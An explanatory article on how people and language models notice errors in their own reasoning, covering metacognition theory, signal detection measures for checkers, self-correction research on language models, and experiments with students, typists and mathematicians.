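# How people and language models catch errors in their own reasoning

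## What is metacognition, and what does catching one's own error involve?

Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking. It includes what people know about how their own minds work, as well as monitoring and control, which means judging how their thinking is going as it happens and changing what they do as a result. One of its main uses is noticing errors in reasoning. Psychologists have studied metacognition since the 1970s, at first mostly in children. Computer scientists now study many of the same questions in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

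The American psychologist John Flavell, who introduced the term "metacognition", began his article *Metacognition and Cognitive Monitoring* (1979) with children who wrongly said they had memorised a list. The example came from an earlier experiment of his, reported in *Developmental changes in memorization processes* (Flavell, Friedrichs and Hoyt, 1970). Children from nursery school, kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade studied a set of items until they felt sure they could remember all of them. When the older children said they were ready, they could usually recall the whole set. Younger children said they were ready but then left items out. They may also have had weaker memories, but they could have made up for that by studying longer. They stopped because they mistakenly believed they had studied enough.

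Adults make the same mistake. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, describe an experiment in which college students were told to study each item until they were sure they would get it right on a test. The students then recalled 49% of the items. They had one chance to study each item, and Nelson and Narens allow that repeated sessions might turn out differently.

### Flavell's model

Flavell proposed that people keep watch over their thinking through four things that act on one another: metacognitive knowledge, metacognitive experiences, goals and strategies.

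Metacognitive knowledge is what a person believes about how minds work, including their own. Flavell divided it into knowledge of persons, tasks and strategies. A child who believes she is better at arithmetic than at spelling has knowledge about a person. Knowing that the gist of a story is easier to recall than its exact words is knowledge about tasks, and knowing which methods suit which jobs is knowledge about strategies. In practice the three mix, as when someone thinks that he, unlike his brother, should make notes before a certain kind of exam. Such beliefs can be false, or can be true but not come to mind when they would help.

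A metacognitive experience is a conscious thought or feeling about one's current mental task, such as a sudden sense of not having understood what someone just said. Goals are what the person is trying to achieve, and strategies are what the person does to achieve them.

Flavell's example of a strategy was adding up a column of figures. Adding them once to find the total is a cognitive strategy. Adding them again to make sure the total is right is a metacognitive strategy. The two additions differ only in purpose. All four parts of the model can appear in this task. A vague doubt about the total (an experience), perhaps strengthened by the belief that one is careless with long columns (knowledge), leads to the aim of checking (a goal), and so to the second addition (a strategy). If the two totals differ, that produces a new experience, and the cycle starts again.

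Later writers have used "metacognition" much more broadly. Georghiades (2004) mentions derived terms such as "metalistening" and "metapersuasion", and reports complaints that science educators disagree about what metacognition is and how to recognise it.

### Monitoring and control

Nelson and Narens gave the subject a simpler and more mechanical framework. They split mental activity into an object level, where the work gets done, and a meta level, which holds a model of that work. Monitoring carries information from the object level up to the meta level and updates the model. Control carries information back down and starts, continues or stops some activity. They compared the two to a telephone handset, with monitoring as listening and control as speaking. A caller who only speaks learns nothing about the other end, and a system that only controls likewise cannot find out whether its instructions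 worked.

The meta level relies entirely on its model, and that model can be consistently wrong. In experiments that began in 1976, Nelson and Narens showed people pairs of numbers and words, once each, and asked which pairs they would be more likely to recognise later. People's judgments were highly consistent but barely predicted which pairs they recognised. For a while, Nelson and Narens compared people's view of their own memories to a fun-house mirror, which distorts an image the same way every time. They eventually concluded that the pairs had never registered well enough in long-term memory for people to monitor them.

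Monitoring and control can also occur separately. A student may sense that a sum is wrong and hand it in anyway, which is monitoring without control. Another may redo every sum, doubtful or not, which is control without monitoring. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) applies this distinction to language models. The model answers a question and then chooses whether to keep or withdraw the answer. A model that withdraws every answer, or none, is following a blanket policy. Only selective withdrawal of wrong answers suggests that the model is using information about its errors to decide.

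### Detection, localisation and correction

Self-checking here means examining one's own reasoning or answer for errors. It takes up to three steps: detection (noticing that something is wrong), localisation (finding where) and correction (fixing it). *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) divides the task this way for language models. Safety researchers had already divided it in nearly the same way for people who operate machines. *User strategies in recovering from errors in man–machine systems* (Kontogiannis, 1999) lists detection, explanation and correction. The second step differs because an operator facing an alarm needs to know the cause of the trouble, while someone checking a written argument mostly needs to find the faulty line.

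In the column of figures, noticing that two totals disagree is detection, and finding that a carried 1 was dropped in the tens is localisation. Discarding the work and adding again skips localisation, and may be quicker for a short sum. Redoing a long proof or a large computer program takes a lot of work, and the new attempt can introduce new errors.

For language models, locating an error may be the hardest step. According to *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), models can repair an error once someone shows them where it is, but they cannot reliably find it themselves. However, in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had models write their reasoning as a series of separate, complete thoughts, then identify the first faulty one and resume from the last sound one. This method used no outside help and did better than other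 recent self-correction methods, so part of the difficulty may lie in how the reasoning is laid out.

Telling a model the wrong location of its error can leave it less likely to correct the error than telling it nothing. Li gave three older models their own guesses about where their errors lay as hints. GPT-3.5 corrected 15.5% of its wrong solutions with the hints and 26.8% without them, while Claude 3 Haiku corrected 12.8% with them and 29.1% without. DeepSeek-Chat improved from 5 corrections in 30 to 8, but that is too few cases to draw much of a conclusion.

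### How a language model rereads its own answer

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program running the model picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model's own earlier words therefore become part of its input, just like the user's question. The model cannot erase them, so it can only correct a mistake later in the text.

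One can ask a model to check its work. In Li's experiments, the request contained the question, the model's previous solution and an instruction to go over each step carefully. If the request gives no outside information about whether the answer was right, researchers call the revision intrinsic self-correction. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, can also go back over earlier steps without being asked.

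A person who rereads a calculation remembers something of having done it. A model given its old answer in a new conversation has only the text from the first attempt, and it could be given another author's solution in exactly the same form. Checking one's own work is still different from checking someone else's, for models as for people, because whatever caused the original error may also affect the check. A verifier is a person, model or program that judges whether reasoning is correct, whoever wrote it.

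### Measuring a checker

Suppose a person or a model gives 100 answers, 80 of them right. A checker then flags the answers it judges to be wrong.

| | Flagged as wrong | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Right answers | 8 | 72 | 80 |

The hit rate is the share of wrong answers that the checker flags, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. The false alarm rate is the share of right answers that it flags, here 8 out of 80, or 10%. Neither rate alone shows how good the checker is, since a checker that flags everything has a hit rate of 100%. Counting correct verdicts is not much better, because this checker is right about 84 of the 100 answers and one that never flagged anything would be right about 80.

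Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people pick out faint sounds and other stimuli, combines the two rates in a more useful way. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain the idea. Applied to checking, it assumes that every answer arouses some amount of suspicion, and that the checker flags an answer when the suspicion passes a certain level, the criterion. Wrong answers arouse more suspicion on average, but the amounts vary, so that the wrong answers and the right ones form two overlapping bell curves. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the curves, measured in standard deviations:

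d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. In the example, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is about 1.5. A d′ of zero would mean the checker could not tell wrong answers from right ones.

Response bias is the checker's general tendency to call answers "wrong" or "right", apart from its sensitivity. One common measure, c, is the distance from the criterion to the point where the two curves cross. Here c is about 0.5 toward "right", so this checker is somewhat biased against flagging answers. With the same d′ and no bias, it would flag about 78% of the wrong answers and 22% of the right ones. It would catch roughly 16 wrong answers instead of 12, but raise 18 false alarms instead of 8.

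Confusing sensitivity with bias has had practical consequences. Stanislaw and Todorov relate that in the 1940s, radiologists were disturbed that colleagues could classify the same X-ray differently. The classifications differed partly because the radiologists used different criteria. Radiologists were later instructed to go through all the images with a low criterion first, then look again at the suspicious ones with a high criterion.

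The hit rate minus the false alarm rate still depends on bias. Cacioli's main measure for language models is a difference of this kind, subtracting the rate at which a model withdraws right answers from the rate at which it withdraws wrong ones. The difference is 50 percentage points for the checker in the table, but it would be about 56 if the checker had no bias and the same ability to tell wrong answers from right ones.

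The measure d′ has a weakness of its own, and it affects self-checking in particular. The formula assumes that both curves are normal and equally wide. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, consider this more or less acceptable when people judge something in the outside world, a description that fits someone else's solution. When people judge their own answers, the assumption generally fails, and d′ can then shift with bias after all. (Fleming and Lau count a hit the other way round, as high confidence in a right answer. In the example that gives rates of 90% and 40%, and the same d′.)

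They recommend measures that avoid the assumption. One is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which requires a graded score instead of a yes-or-no flag. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right answer, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The example contains 1,600 such pairs. Using only the flags, the AUROC is 0.75, because so many pairs are tied. If the checker gave finely graded scores that followed the assumed bell curves, it would be about 0.86.

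AUROC also depends on how hard the task is. Someone who guesses on every question cannot tell which guesses were right, even with good self-knowledge, because they were right by chance. Comparing the AUROC of a strong performer with that of a weak one can therefore mislead. To allow for this, Fleming and Lau favour a measure called meta-d′, which is the task sensitivity (d′) that would produce the observed confidence ratings if the person judged their own answers ideally. Dividing meta-d′ by the person's actual d′ gives what they call metacognitive efficiency. A value of 1 is ideal, and a value of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence behind the answers was lost when the person rated their confidence.

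Calibration, by contrast, is how closely the confidence a person or model states, in words or numbers, matches the share of answers that are right. An answerer who said "80% sure" after each of the 100 answers in the example would be perfectly calibrated, but those ratings would not help identify the wrong answers, and their AUROC would be 0.5. Fleming and Lau describe the opposite case, a person who gives 90% confidence to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one, but gets only 60% right. She is badly overconfident, yet her ratings perfectly separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

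### When checking lowers accuracy

What happens after the flag also counts. Let the repair rate be the share of flagged wrong answers that end up right, and the spoiling rate the share of flagged right answers that end up wrong. Then:

change in accuracy = (share wrong × hit rate × repair rate) − (share right × false alarm rate × spoiling rate)

If revision corrects half of the 12 flagged wrong answers and makes all 8 of the flagged right answers wrong, it gains 6 answers in 100 (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5) and loses 8 (0.8 × 0.1 × 1). Accuracy falls from 80% to 78%, even though the checker is far better than chance.

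Right answers outnumber wrong ones here by four to one, so even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms. When a question has only one right answer, any change to a right answer spoils it, but a change to a wrong answer may just produce another wrong one. With these repair and spoiling rates, the checker would need a hit rate eight times its false alarm rate to break even, but its hit rate is only six times as high.

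The spoiling rate can be far below 100%. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, flagged 178 wrong arithmetic steps and 22 right ones. A follow-up message then had the model recompute each flagged step. At best this repaired 11.8% of the errors, but the model left nearly all of the right steps unchanged, so there was a net gain despite the low repair rate. The flags came from the probe, not from the model checking its own work.

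Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, write the same sum differently. They add up the right answers that survive a check and the wrong answers that it repairs, a division that goes back to *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024). In the example, 90% of right answers survive and 30% of all wrong answers become right, and 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 is again 0.78. Their version shows what repeated checking does. If both rates stay the same from round to round, accuracy moves toward a fixed limit:

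limit = share of wrong answers repaired ÷ (share of wrong answers repaired + share of right answers spoiled)

This comes to 0.3 ÷ 0.4, or 75%, whatever the starting accuracy. The same checker therefore lowers the accuracy of an answerer who starts at 80% toward 75%, and raises that of one who starts at 60%, who reaches 66% after the first check. Yang and colleagues found that the predicted curves fitted well over five rounds of self-correction on a range of models and tests. Comparing strong and weak answerers this way needs some caution, because the errors a strong answerer still makes may be harder to spot and repair, in which case the rates would also differ.

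Flavell already had such doubts in his 1979 article. He thought that most people, especially children, monitor their thinking too little, but he also asked whether monitoring might do more harm than good if used excessively or indiscriminately. He pictured an obsessive so busy criticising every judgment that he could not act. The checker example supports his concern about excess. If the checker flagged answers more readily, catching 78% of the wrong ones and also flagging 22% of the right ones, it would catch more errors, but accuracy after revision would fall to about 70%.

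*Why Metacognition Is Not Always Helpful* (Norman, 2020) describes drawbacks of metacognition that a count of right answers doesn't measure. Attending to one's own thinking can interfere with the task, take more effort than it is worth, and make a person unhappy if they judge themselves harshly.

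## How do people notice mistakes in their own reasoning?

People usually notice their own mistakes because a result looks odd or because they sense a wrong move as they make it. They catch fewer by rechecking work that seemed fine. Much of the evidence comes from the 1980s, when psychologists asked people to think aloud while solving problems and so recorded when they noticed errors.

### Errors in statistics problems

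In Allwood and Montgomery's *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving* (1982), people thought aloud while solving two statistics problems. They made 56 errors and caught 25 of them, or about 45%. Around half of the errors they caught were computational. The most common clue was an extreme value; an invented example is an average larger than every number averaged. People also found errors through what the researchers called spontaneous discoveries, or because they were unhappy with some part of a solution other than the number.

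People can easily notice a mistake that produces an extreme value, because they need only a rough idea of what the answer should be. They won't notice a mistake this way if the answer is still believable, which can happen even when they pick the wrong formula.

Ten people also received instructions after each step to check the previous one in various ways. This eliminated nine errors, but people strongly tended to follow the instructions by routine or without much thought. In Flavell's example of the column of figures, adding a second time is the obvious way to check. Some people in this study did find errors by redoing a solution, but only when responding to the instructions.

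Allwood followed this in 1984 with a study in which sixteen people again thought aloud while working on two statistics problems. They detected 69% of their errors, according to *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998). Allwood examined the episodes in which people evaluated their own work and found three kinds that led them to detect errors. In a standard check, the person goes back over something as a precaution, with no sign of trouble. In an error suspicion, something seems strange but the person can't say what is wrong, so they have detected an error without localising it. In a direct error hypothesis, the person suddenly thinks of a particular error, such as having divided by the wrong number, and if they are right, they have both detected and localised it. *Prospective issues for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005)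 lists a fourth kind, affirmative evaluation, in which the person judges a result by what they already know about the expected answer.

People detected 64% of execution errors (steps they carried out wrongly) through direct hypotheses, but only 23% of errors in the choice of method. Suspicions led them to 22% of execution errors and 26% of method errors, and standard checks to only another 2% and 5%.

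The low figures for standard checks depend partly on how often people made one, so they don't show that such checks are useless. Panko (2008), in *Thinking is Bad*, notes that Allwood's standard checks often found problems that the other episodes had missed, and suggests that people who build spreadsheets check every formula just after entering it. Aviation gives some support for this. Alexander studied incident reports, most of them from pilots, and found that most lapses (failures to do something required) were found through routine checks of the aircraft's settings and performance. Flying involves various required checks, whereas Allwood's participants could choose whether to check.

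These percentages are all hit rates. Without the matching false alarm rates, we can't tell how well people distinguished their wrong steps from their right ones.

### Slips, faulty methods and omissions

Psychologists often sort errors using James Reason's scheme. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, he describes slips and lapses as departures from what the person currently intends, and mistakes as departures from a suitable route to the goal. Blavier and colleagues illustrate all three with making coffee. Pouring milk into the machine instead of water is a slip, and forgetting to make the coffee is a lapse. Boiling the water before putting it in the machine is a mistake, because the person follows their plan, but the plan is wrong.

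Allwood's categories roughly match these. People caught some kinds of error far more often than others. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2008) reports that the participants made a total of 327 errors. The table combines Panko's figures with Alexander's breakdown of the errors by type.

| Kind of error | Share of errors made | Share caught | Share of errors remaining at the end |
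|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a step wrongly | 62% | 83% | 29% |
| Using a wrong method | 21% | 48% | 40%, including the row below |
| Higher-level mathematical error | 5% | 25% | (included above) |
| Skipping a step | 9% | 0% | 29% |

Alexander gives slightly higher detection rates, 87% for execution errors and 52% for method errors, but the order is the same. The rate for higher-level errors is based on only about 16 cases. Participants noticed none of the roughly 29 skipped steps.

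Self-checking changed the mix of errors as well as their number. Skipped steps accounted for about 9% of the errors people made but nearly 30% of those left after checking. Readers of a finished solution, even one its author has checked, should expect faulty methods and missing steps to make up a larger share of its errors than of those the author originally made.

Slips are easier to catch than mistakes because they conflict with the person's intention. Someone who meant to write 17 and wrote 71 still has the right number in mind and can compare the two. A mistake causes no such conflict, because the action matches the plan. Blavier and colleagues conclude that people can detect mistakes only through their outcomes, which requires some idea of the right outcome. People often don't have one. Reason, in a passage quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, adds that the best plan isn't always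 obvious, so mistakes can go unnoticed for long periods and people may still argue about them after they are found. Repeating the work helps little, because a person who applies the wrong formula twice will get the same wrong answer twice and may trust it more.

Omissions are hard to notice because rereading a solution shows only what was written. To spot a missing step, the reader needs a separate idea of what the solution should contain. Alexander explains that people are also unlikely to watch for the effects of an action they never took, and describes a 1962 hospital study by Barker in which an observer watched nine nurses give medication. The observer recorded 93 errors, none of which the nurses had noticed. The largest group, 37%, were doses the nurses had failed to give.

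However, mistakes are not always so much harder to catch than slips. Rizzo and colleagues (1987), whose results Alexander also reports, asked sixteen people to think aloud while using a computer database. They caught 1,097 of their 1,277 errors, or 86%. The researchers separated mistakes in applying a familiar rule from mistakes in working something out afresh. In one version of the task, people missed similar shares of each type of error: 16% of slips and lapses, 14% of rule-based mistakes and 18% of mistakes in working something out. In the second version, they missed 5%, 6% and 32%. Because a database responds to each request, bad plans may have shown up sooner than they do on paper. Even in the first version, people caught 72% of slips and lapses through a direct hypothesis, but caught 57% of mistakes in working something out through a vague suspicion.

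In *Thinking is Bad*, Panko gives rough detection rates for spreadsheets that follow the same order as Allwood's:

- 85% to 99% for slips and lapses, such as typing a wrong number or pointing to the wrong cell
- 40% to 60% for wrong formulas
- about 0% for errors in the overall model, including omissions

He pooled these rates from studies of people building and testing spreadsheets, so the differences between the rates may partly reflect differences between the studies. Some people were checking their own work, and others were looking for errors an experimenter had planted.

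That difference may even reverse the order. In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008), professionals corrected 79% of planted formula errors but only 68% of planted data-entry errors. Students corrected 63% of each. But students in an earlier study by Howe and Simkin followed Panko's order, correcting 72% of data-entry errors and 54% of formula errors. If people catch their own slips by comparing what they did with what they meant to do, they should lose that advantage when checking a stranger's spreadsheet, because they don't know what the stranger meant to type. Blavier and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Doireau and others in which outsiders detected mistakes more easily than slips, which fits this explanation.

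### Everyday errors

For *Detection of Everyday Errors* (1994), the psychologist Abigail Sellen had people keep diaries of their errors. The paper draws on nearly 600 slips and mistakes, from clumsy movements and memory lapses to errors of judgement. Sellen sorted the ways people noticed them into three broad categories.

In action-based detection, people notice something wrong in the action itself. A typist may know, without looking at the screen, that a finger hit the wrong key. In outcome-based detection, people notice the error from its result, either because the result differs from what they expected or because it matches an error they know they tend to make. Blavier and colleagues give the example of people who check the date they have written in January because they know they tend to write the old year. In detection through limiting functions, something in the environment prevents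 the person from continuing, as when a wrong key won't open a door. Sometimes none of these works and another person has to point out the error.

Alexander gives figures from the diaries of 75 people. They noticed 39.5% of all the errors from their outcomes, 11.2% from the actions themselves, and 7.6% through limiting functions. Other people caught 15.6%. The remaining 26.2% were lapses, which Sellen left out of this breakdown because she thought people detect them through a fundamentally different process, often when something reminds them. Excluding lapses, people noticed just over half of the errors from their outcomes.

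A diary can include only errors that someone noticed, so these figures describe how errors are noticed but don't measure how many go unnoticed. The nurses in Barker's study, for example, would have recorded no errors because they hadn't noticed any.

Mistakes in reasoning can also be harder to notice than everyday mistakes, such as using the wrong key, because they seldom stop a person from continuing. Some formal work is an exception. A program with a misplaced bracket, for example, often won't run.

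### What typists notice and what their fingers do

People can also react to an error without being able to report it, as the psychologists Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump demonstrated with skilled typists in 2010. The typists typed words shown on a screen, and their typing appeared below. Without telling them, the experimenters had the computer correct some of their errors and insert errors into some words they had typed correctly. The computer also timed their keystrokes, because typists normally slow down just after hitting a wrong key.

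Afterwards, according to National Geographic's *Two ways of spotting mistakes while typing*, the experimenters first asked the typists whether they had noticed anything about their errors, then asked directly whether the computer might have corrected some of them. Most of the typists took credit for the corrections and accepted the inserted errors as their own. Even after the direct question, around 20% had noticed nothing unusual. The typists' speed followed a different pattern from their answers.

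| What the typist typed | What the screen showed | Typing speed afterwards | What the typist usually believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right word | Right word | Normal | Right |
| Wrong word | Wrong word | Slower | Wrong |
| Wrong word | Right word (secretly corrected) | Slower | Right |
| Right word | Wrong word (secretly inserted error) | Normal | Wrong |

Logan and Crump ran two further experiments. In one, typists judged each word immediately after typing it, which made forgetting a less likely explanation, but they made the same misjudgments. In the other, the experimenters warned typists that the computer might change their words. These typists became fairly good at recognising inserted errors but still tended to take credit for the computer's corrections.

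Logan and Crump concluded from the last two rows of the table that one process monitors the keystrokes, while another judges the words on the screen and provides what the typist reports. Typists slowed after a corrected error without reporting it, but they reported inserted errors without slowing. A single error signal could explain the first result if a weak signal was enough to slow the fingers but only a strong one reached awareness. It couldn't also explain the second, because a signal strong enough to be reported should have slowed the typists too. Researchers have since looked for a similar gap between language models' internal activity and what they write.

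Typists can slow down around their errors even when they can't see what they are typing. Kalfaoğlu and Stafford (2013) had people type 100 sentences this way and found that wrong keystrokes, and the ones just after, were slower than comparable correct ones. Before an error, typing speed was normal on average but more variable, which suggests that the slowing was not just part of whatever had caused the error.

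The correction can come even earlier. Blavier and colleagues describe experiments in which people had to choose quickly between two responses. Sometimes the muscle for the wrong response began to contract, too weakly to produce a movement, before the person made the correct response. In several studies, these false starts were ten times as common as actual errors.

### From typing to reasoning

A skilled typist can check each keystroke against the letter they meant to type, but someone working through a problem doesn't yet have the right answer to check against. A similar fast check might work for the parts of reasoning that resemble typing, such as copying a figure or recalling that seven eights are 56. It wouldn't catch a badly chosen method, because each step would be what the person intended.

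A recent experiment comes closer to reasoning. In *Characterizing the behavioural correlates of error awareness*, Niessen, Wickert and colleagues (2026) showed people four targets, for example a blue ball, a green ice cream, a red chair and a yellow bird, and then two more pictures. If one of these two pictures matched a target in both colour and kind, people had to choose that target. Otherwise, they had to choose the target whose colour and kind were both missing from the two pictures. They answered under time pressure and then said whether their answer was right, maybe right, maybe wrong or wrong.

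In the first of two studies with this task, which rule applied affected how many errors people detected but not how many they made, so errors can be harder to notice without being more common. Niessen and colleagues argue that people can become aware of an error only if they have gathered enough evidence to work out the correct response. Someone who has misunderstood the problem can't meet that condition, however carefully they check.

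Researchers still disagree about why people slow down after an error. They may be taking more care, or the error may only have disrupted them because it was a rare event. The typists' slowing shows that something in them responded differently to right and wrong keystrokes, but not that the response helped them type better.

The process that checks the screen is probably more relevant to reasoning, since a person checking an argument mostly looks at what is on the page. Logan and Crump's typists accepted words they had typed wrongly because the words looked right on the screen. Allwood and Montgomery's participants also relied on appearances, and the errors they caught most often were those that made a number look extreme.

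## How do experts and novices differ when they check reasoning?

Experts working on an unfamiliar problem review their progress more often than novices do. They are also much better at rejecting clearly flawed arguments that someone else has written. Researchers studied these two kinds of checking separately, and a person could be good at one and poor at the other.

### Reviewing one's own progress

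Schoenfeld's *Learning to think mathematically* uses timelines to show how people divide their time on a difficult problem between reading, analysing, exploring, planning, implementing and verifying. In one typical attempt, two students working together read the problem, quickly chose an approach and stuck with it for the full 20 minutes, despite clear signs that they were making no progress. Afterwards they couldn't say how the approach would have helped them solve the problem.

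Schoenfeld had more than a hundred videotapes of college and high school students working on unfamiliar problems, and about 60% of the attempts went this way. Students seldom behave like this on routine exercises, because they can tell from the setting which method to use. In a test on quadratic equations, for example, they know they will need the quadratic formula.

A mathematician, by contrast, spent more than half his time making sense of a difficult two-part problem, and he kept commenting on his progress. At one point he said he didn't know exactly where to start, then spent two minutes analysing the problem. At another point he said he needed only one particular technique to finish, then used it. He had plenty of ideas that could have led him astray, but he dropped the ones that didn't seem to be working. He solved the problem, which the vast majority of students did not, even though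 he began with fewer of the necessary facts and procedures readily in mind than most of them.

The students chose a poor method, and people in Allwood's statistics study also often missed this kind of error. To catch it, the students would have had to review their plan as well as their steps. The mathematician's comments were a form of monitoring, and giving up on an unpromising idea was a form of control.

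Schoenfeld considers both timelines fairly typical, but the second shows only one mathematician. He had fewer facts ready for this problem, but he didn't necessarily know less mathematics overall. Long experience may have helped him judge which ideas were worth pursuing.

Schoenfeld's problem-solving course gives better evidence that people can learn to review their progress without first becoming experts. While students worked in small groups, he asked them what exactly they were doing, why, and how it would help. At first they usually had no answer, but they began to discuss their answers in advance, and by the end of the term this had become a habit. After the course, fewer than 20% of their attempts consisted of choosing an approach quickly and never reconsidering it.

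Students also solved more problems. One pair abandoned their first approach after a few minutes and their second after eight and a half minutes of complicated calculation, then started again and soon found a solution. But the course also taught general problem-solving strategies, so reviewing progress may not explain all the improvement.

### Is knowledge enough?

The education researcher Thomas DeFranco studied whether people with advanced mathematical training all solve problems the way Schoenfeld's mathematician did. *What Does It Take to Be an Expert Problem Solver?* (Selden and Selden, 1997) describes the work, which DeFranco published in 1996. In a pilot study with eight PhD mathematicians, many neither solved the problems nor reviewed their progress the way Schoenfeld had led DeFranco to expect.

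At Schoenfeld's suggestion, DeFranco tried again with two groups of eight mathematicians, all men with PhDs. The members of one group were eminent: they had published 836 articles between them, and some had been presidents or vice-presidents of the main American mathematical societies. The other group had published 132 articles and received no such honours. Everyone worked on four problems that had no standard method of solution, and took as long as they needed. The eminent group succeeded in 29 of 32 attempts, and the other group in 7 of 32.

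One problem was to prove that if a side of a triangle is shorter than the average of the other two sides, then the angle opposite it is smaller than the average of the other two angles. Since the angles add up to 180°, this amounts to proving that the angle is less than 60°. One way is to use the law of cosines, which relates a triangle's sides to one of its angles. Someone who has forgotten that law can use the law of sines instead, but has to think of it first. Mathematicians in both groups sometimes couldn't recall a fact they needed for an approach, but this held back only the less eminent group.

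DeFranco also examined how the mathematicians decided what to try, continue or abandon. The eminent mathematicians made better decisions in 22 of their 32 attempts, sometimes wandering but still making progress. The other mathematicians avoided the students' mistake of pursuing a hopeless idea in 17 of their attempts, but failed to make good use of what they knew.

DeFranco and Hilton (2000), in *Característiques distintives entre processos mecànics i processos humans de resolució de problemes*, suggest that the less eminent mathematicians sometimes relied too much on rules and standard procedures. They give the example of 39 × 41, which a computer multiplies by its usual procedure, while a person may notice that the product is 40² − 1, or 1,599. DeFranco and Hilton think some of these mathematicians may have learned to write proofs as mechanically as they had learned to calculate.

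The study shows that a PhD in mathematics is not enough to make someone good at unfamiliar problems, but not that better control explains the whole gap. DeFranco and Hilton say the eminent mathematicians' knowledge, problem-solving skills and beliefs about mathematics also helped them, and a study of 16 people can't separate these influences. A decision to continue may also look wiser once it has led to a solution.

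Monitoring and control are not enough without knowledge, either. Loksa and Ko, in *The Role of Self-Regulation in Programming Problem Solving Process and Success*, had 37 beginners think aloud while writing short programs in pseudo-code, an informal notation without the strict rules of a programming language. The students were taking or had taken an introductory programming course, and some had gone on to a second. Loksa and Ko looked for five kinds of self-regulation, which is roughly monitoring and control under another name:

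- planning the next step
- monitoring progress, such as noting that part of the program is finished
- monitoring understanding
- reflecting on one's own thinking, such as realising that one has misread the question
- explaining to oneself why a decision is right

The researchers counted the lines each student would have needed to add, remove or change to make the program work. They expected students who regulated their work more to do better. Most students regulated their work, but this helped only those who also knew enough programming to solve the problem. Only some of the five kinds of regulation appeared related to the number of errors.

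One problem asked how many years a population would take to double if it grew by 10% a year. A student who had started with a population of 100 stopped partway through to ask whether the program should keep going while the number was less than 200, or while it was less than or equal to 200. The student was monitoring well, but needed to know how loops work to answer the question. (Either version gives eight years, because the population never comes to exactly 200.)

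Like Schoenfeld's students, many of these beginners started before they fully understood the problem. Only 15 of the 37 questioned aloud what it required. Others may have done so silently, since thinking aloud reveals only what people choose to say. All 37 were novices, so the study provides no evidence on whether experts regulate their work differently.

Schoenfeld, DeFranco, and Loksa and Ko studied people working on their own solutions, but none of them compared how well experts and novices find errors in their own finished answers. The experiments that directly compare experts and novices at finding errors had them check someone else's work.

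### Reading someone else's proof

In 2003, Annie and John Selden reported that eight undergraduates did no better than chance when deciding whether four short proofs were valid. The Seldens also wrote that mathematicians agree remarkably well about such questions, but they hadn't tested any. In 2008, Keith Weber gave the same four proofs to eight mathematicians. All eight agreed on only two of the proofs, and one or two people dissented on each of the others.

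Inglis and Alcock made the first direct comparison of experts and novices in 2012, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*. They recruited 18 first-year undergraduates and 12 research mathematicians at Loughborough University in England. Each participant read six purported proofs on a screen, with no time limit, and judged each one valid or invalid while hidden cameras tracked their eyes.

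The first four of the six attempted proofs were ones the Seldens had used, all by students trying to prove that if n² is divisible by 3, then n is too. Inglis and Alcock told participants that the other two had been submitted to a popular mathematics journal. Three of the six contained clear mistakes, and the validity of the other three was debatable.

| Proof | Clear mistake? | Mathematicians who rejected it (of 12) | Students who rejected it (of 18) |
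|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 12 | 9 |
| 2 | No | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | No | 7 | 14 |
| 4 | Yes | 12 | 7 |
| 5 | No | 6 | 7 |
| 6 | Yes | 12 | 10 |

Every mathematician rejected all three clearly flawed proofs. The students rejected them only 26 times out of 54, a hit rate of 48%.

Measuring a false alarm rate requires at least one proof that is definitely sound. The Seldens considered Proof 2 sound, and if they were right, 42% of the mathematicians and 39% of the students wrongly rejected it. One proof gives only a rough estimate, but it suggests that the students could barely tell a flawed proof from a sound one, and that the mathematicians were better at catching errors but no more likely to accept a sound proof.

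All the theorems were true, so readers couldn't spot a mistake by noticing a strange conclusion, which is how people solving statistics problems often did it. Proof 6, for example, is meant to show that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. One of its lines is the false claim that any number with this remainder has a prime factor with the same remainder. The number 9 is a counterexample, since it leaves a remainder of 1 but its only prime factor, 3, leaves a remainder of 3. The rest of the argument follows correctly, so a reader has to question that one line to find the error.

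The mathematicians and students did not differ significantly in total reading time, but they divided that time differently. Students spent 55% of it looking at formulae, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. Both groups spent about six minutes on the formulae across the six proofs, but the mathematicians spent more time on the words, which contain most of a proof's logic.

The students' eyes rested on the formulae for longer at a time, so they may have found the formulae harder to take in. But if this difficulty were the main reason for the difference, they should also have spent more time on the formulae in total.

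The mathematicians also looked back and forth between lines more often than the students, about 79 times per proof compared with 53. Nearly all the extra movements were between neighbouring lines. Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were looking for warrants, the often unstated reasons why one line follows from another. A reader has to notice that a step needs a warrant, work out what it is and decide whether it is correct.

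They tested this idea on Proof 6 by counting how often people looked from one line back to the previous line and then returned. Some lines, such as definitions, don't need a warrant. Mathematicians made 14.9 more of these movements at lines that needed a warrant than at lines that didn't, while students made 5.0 more.

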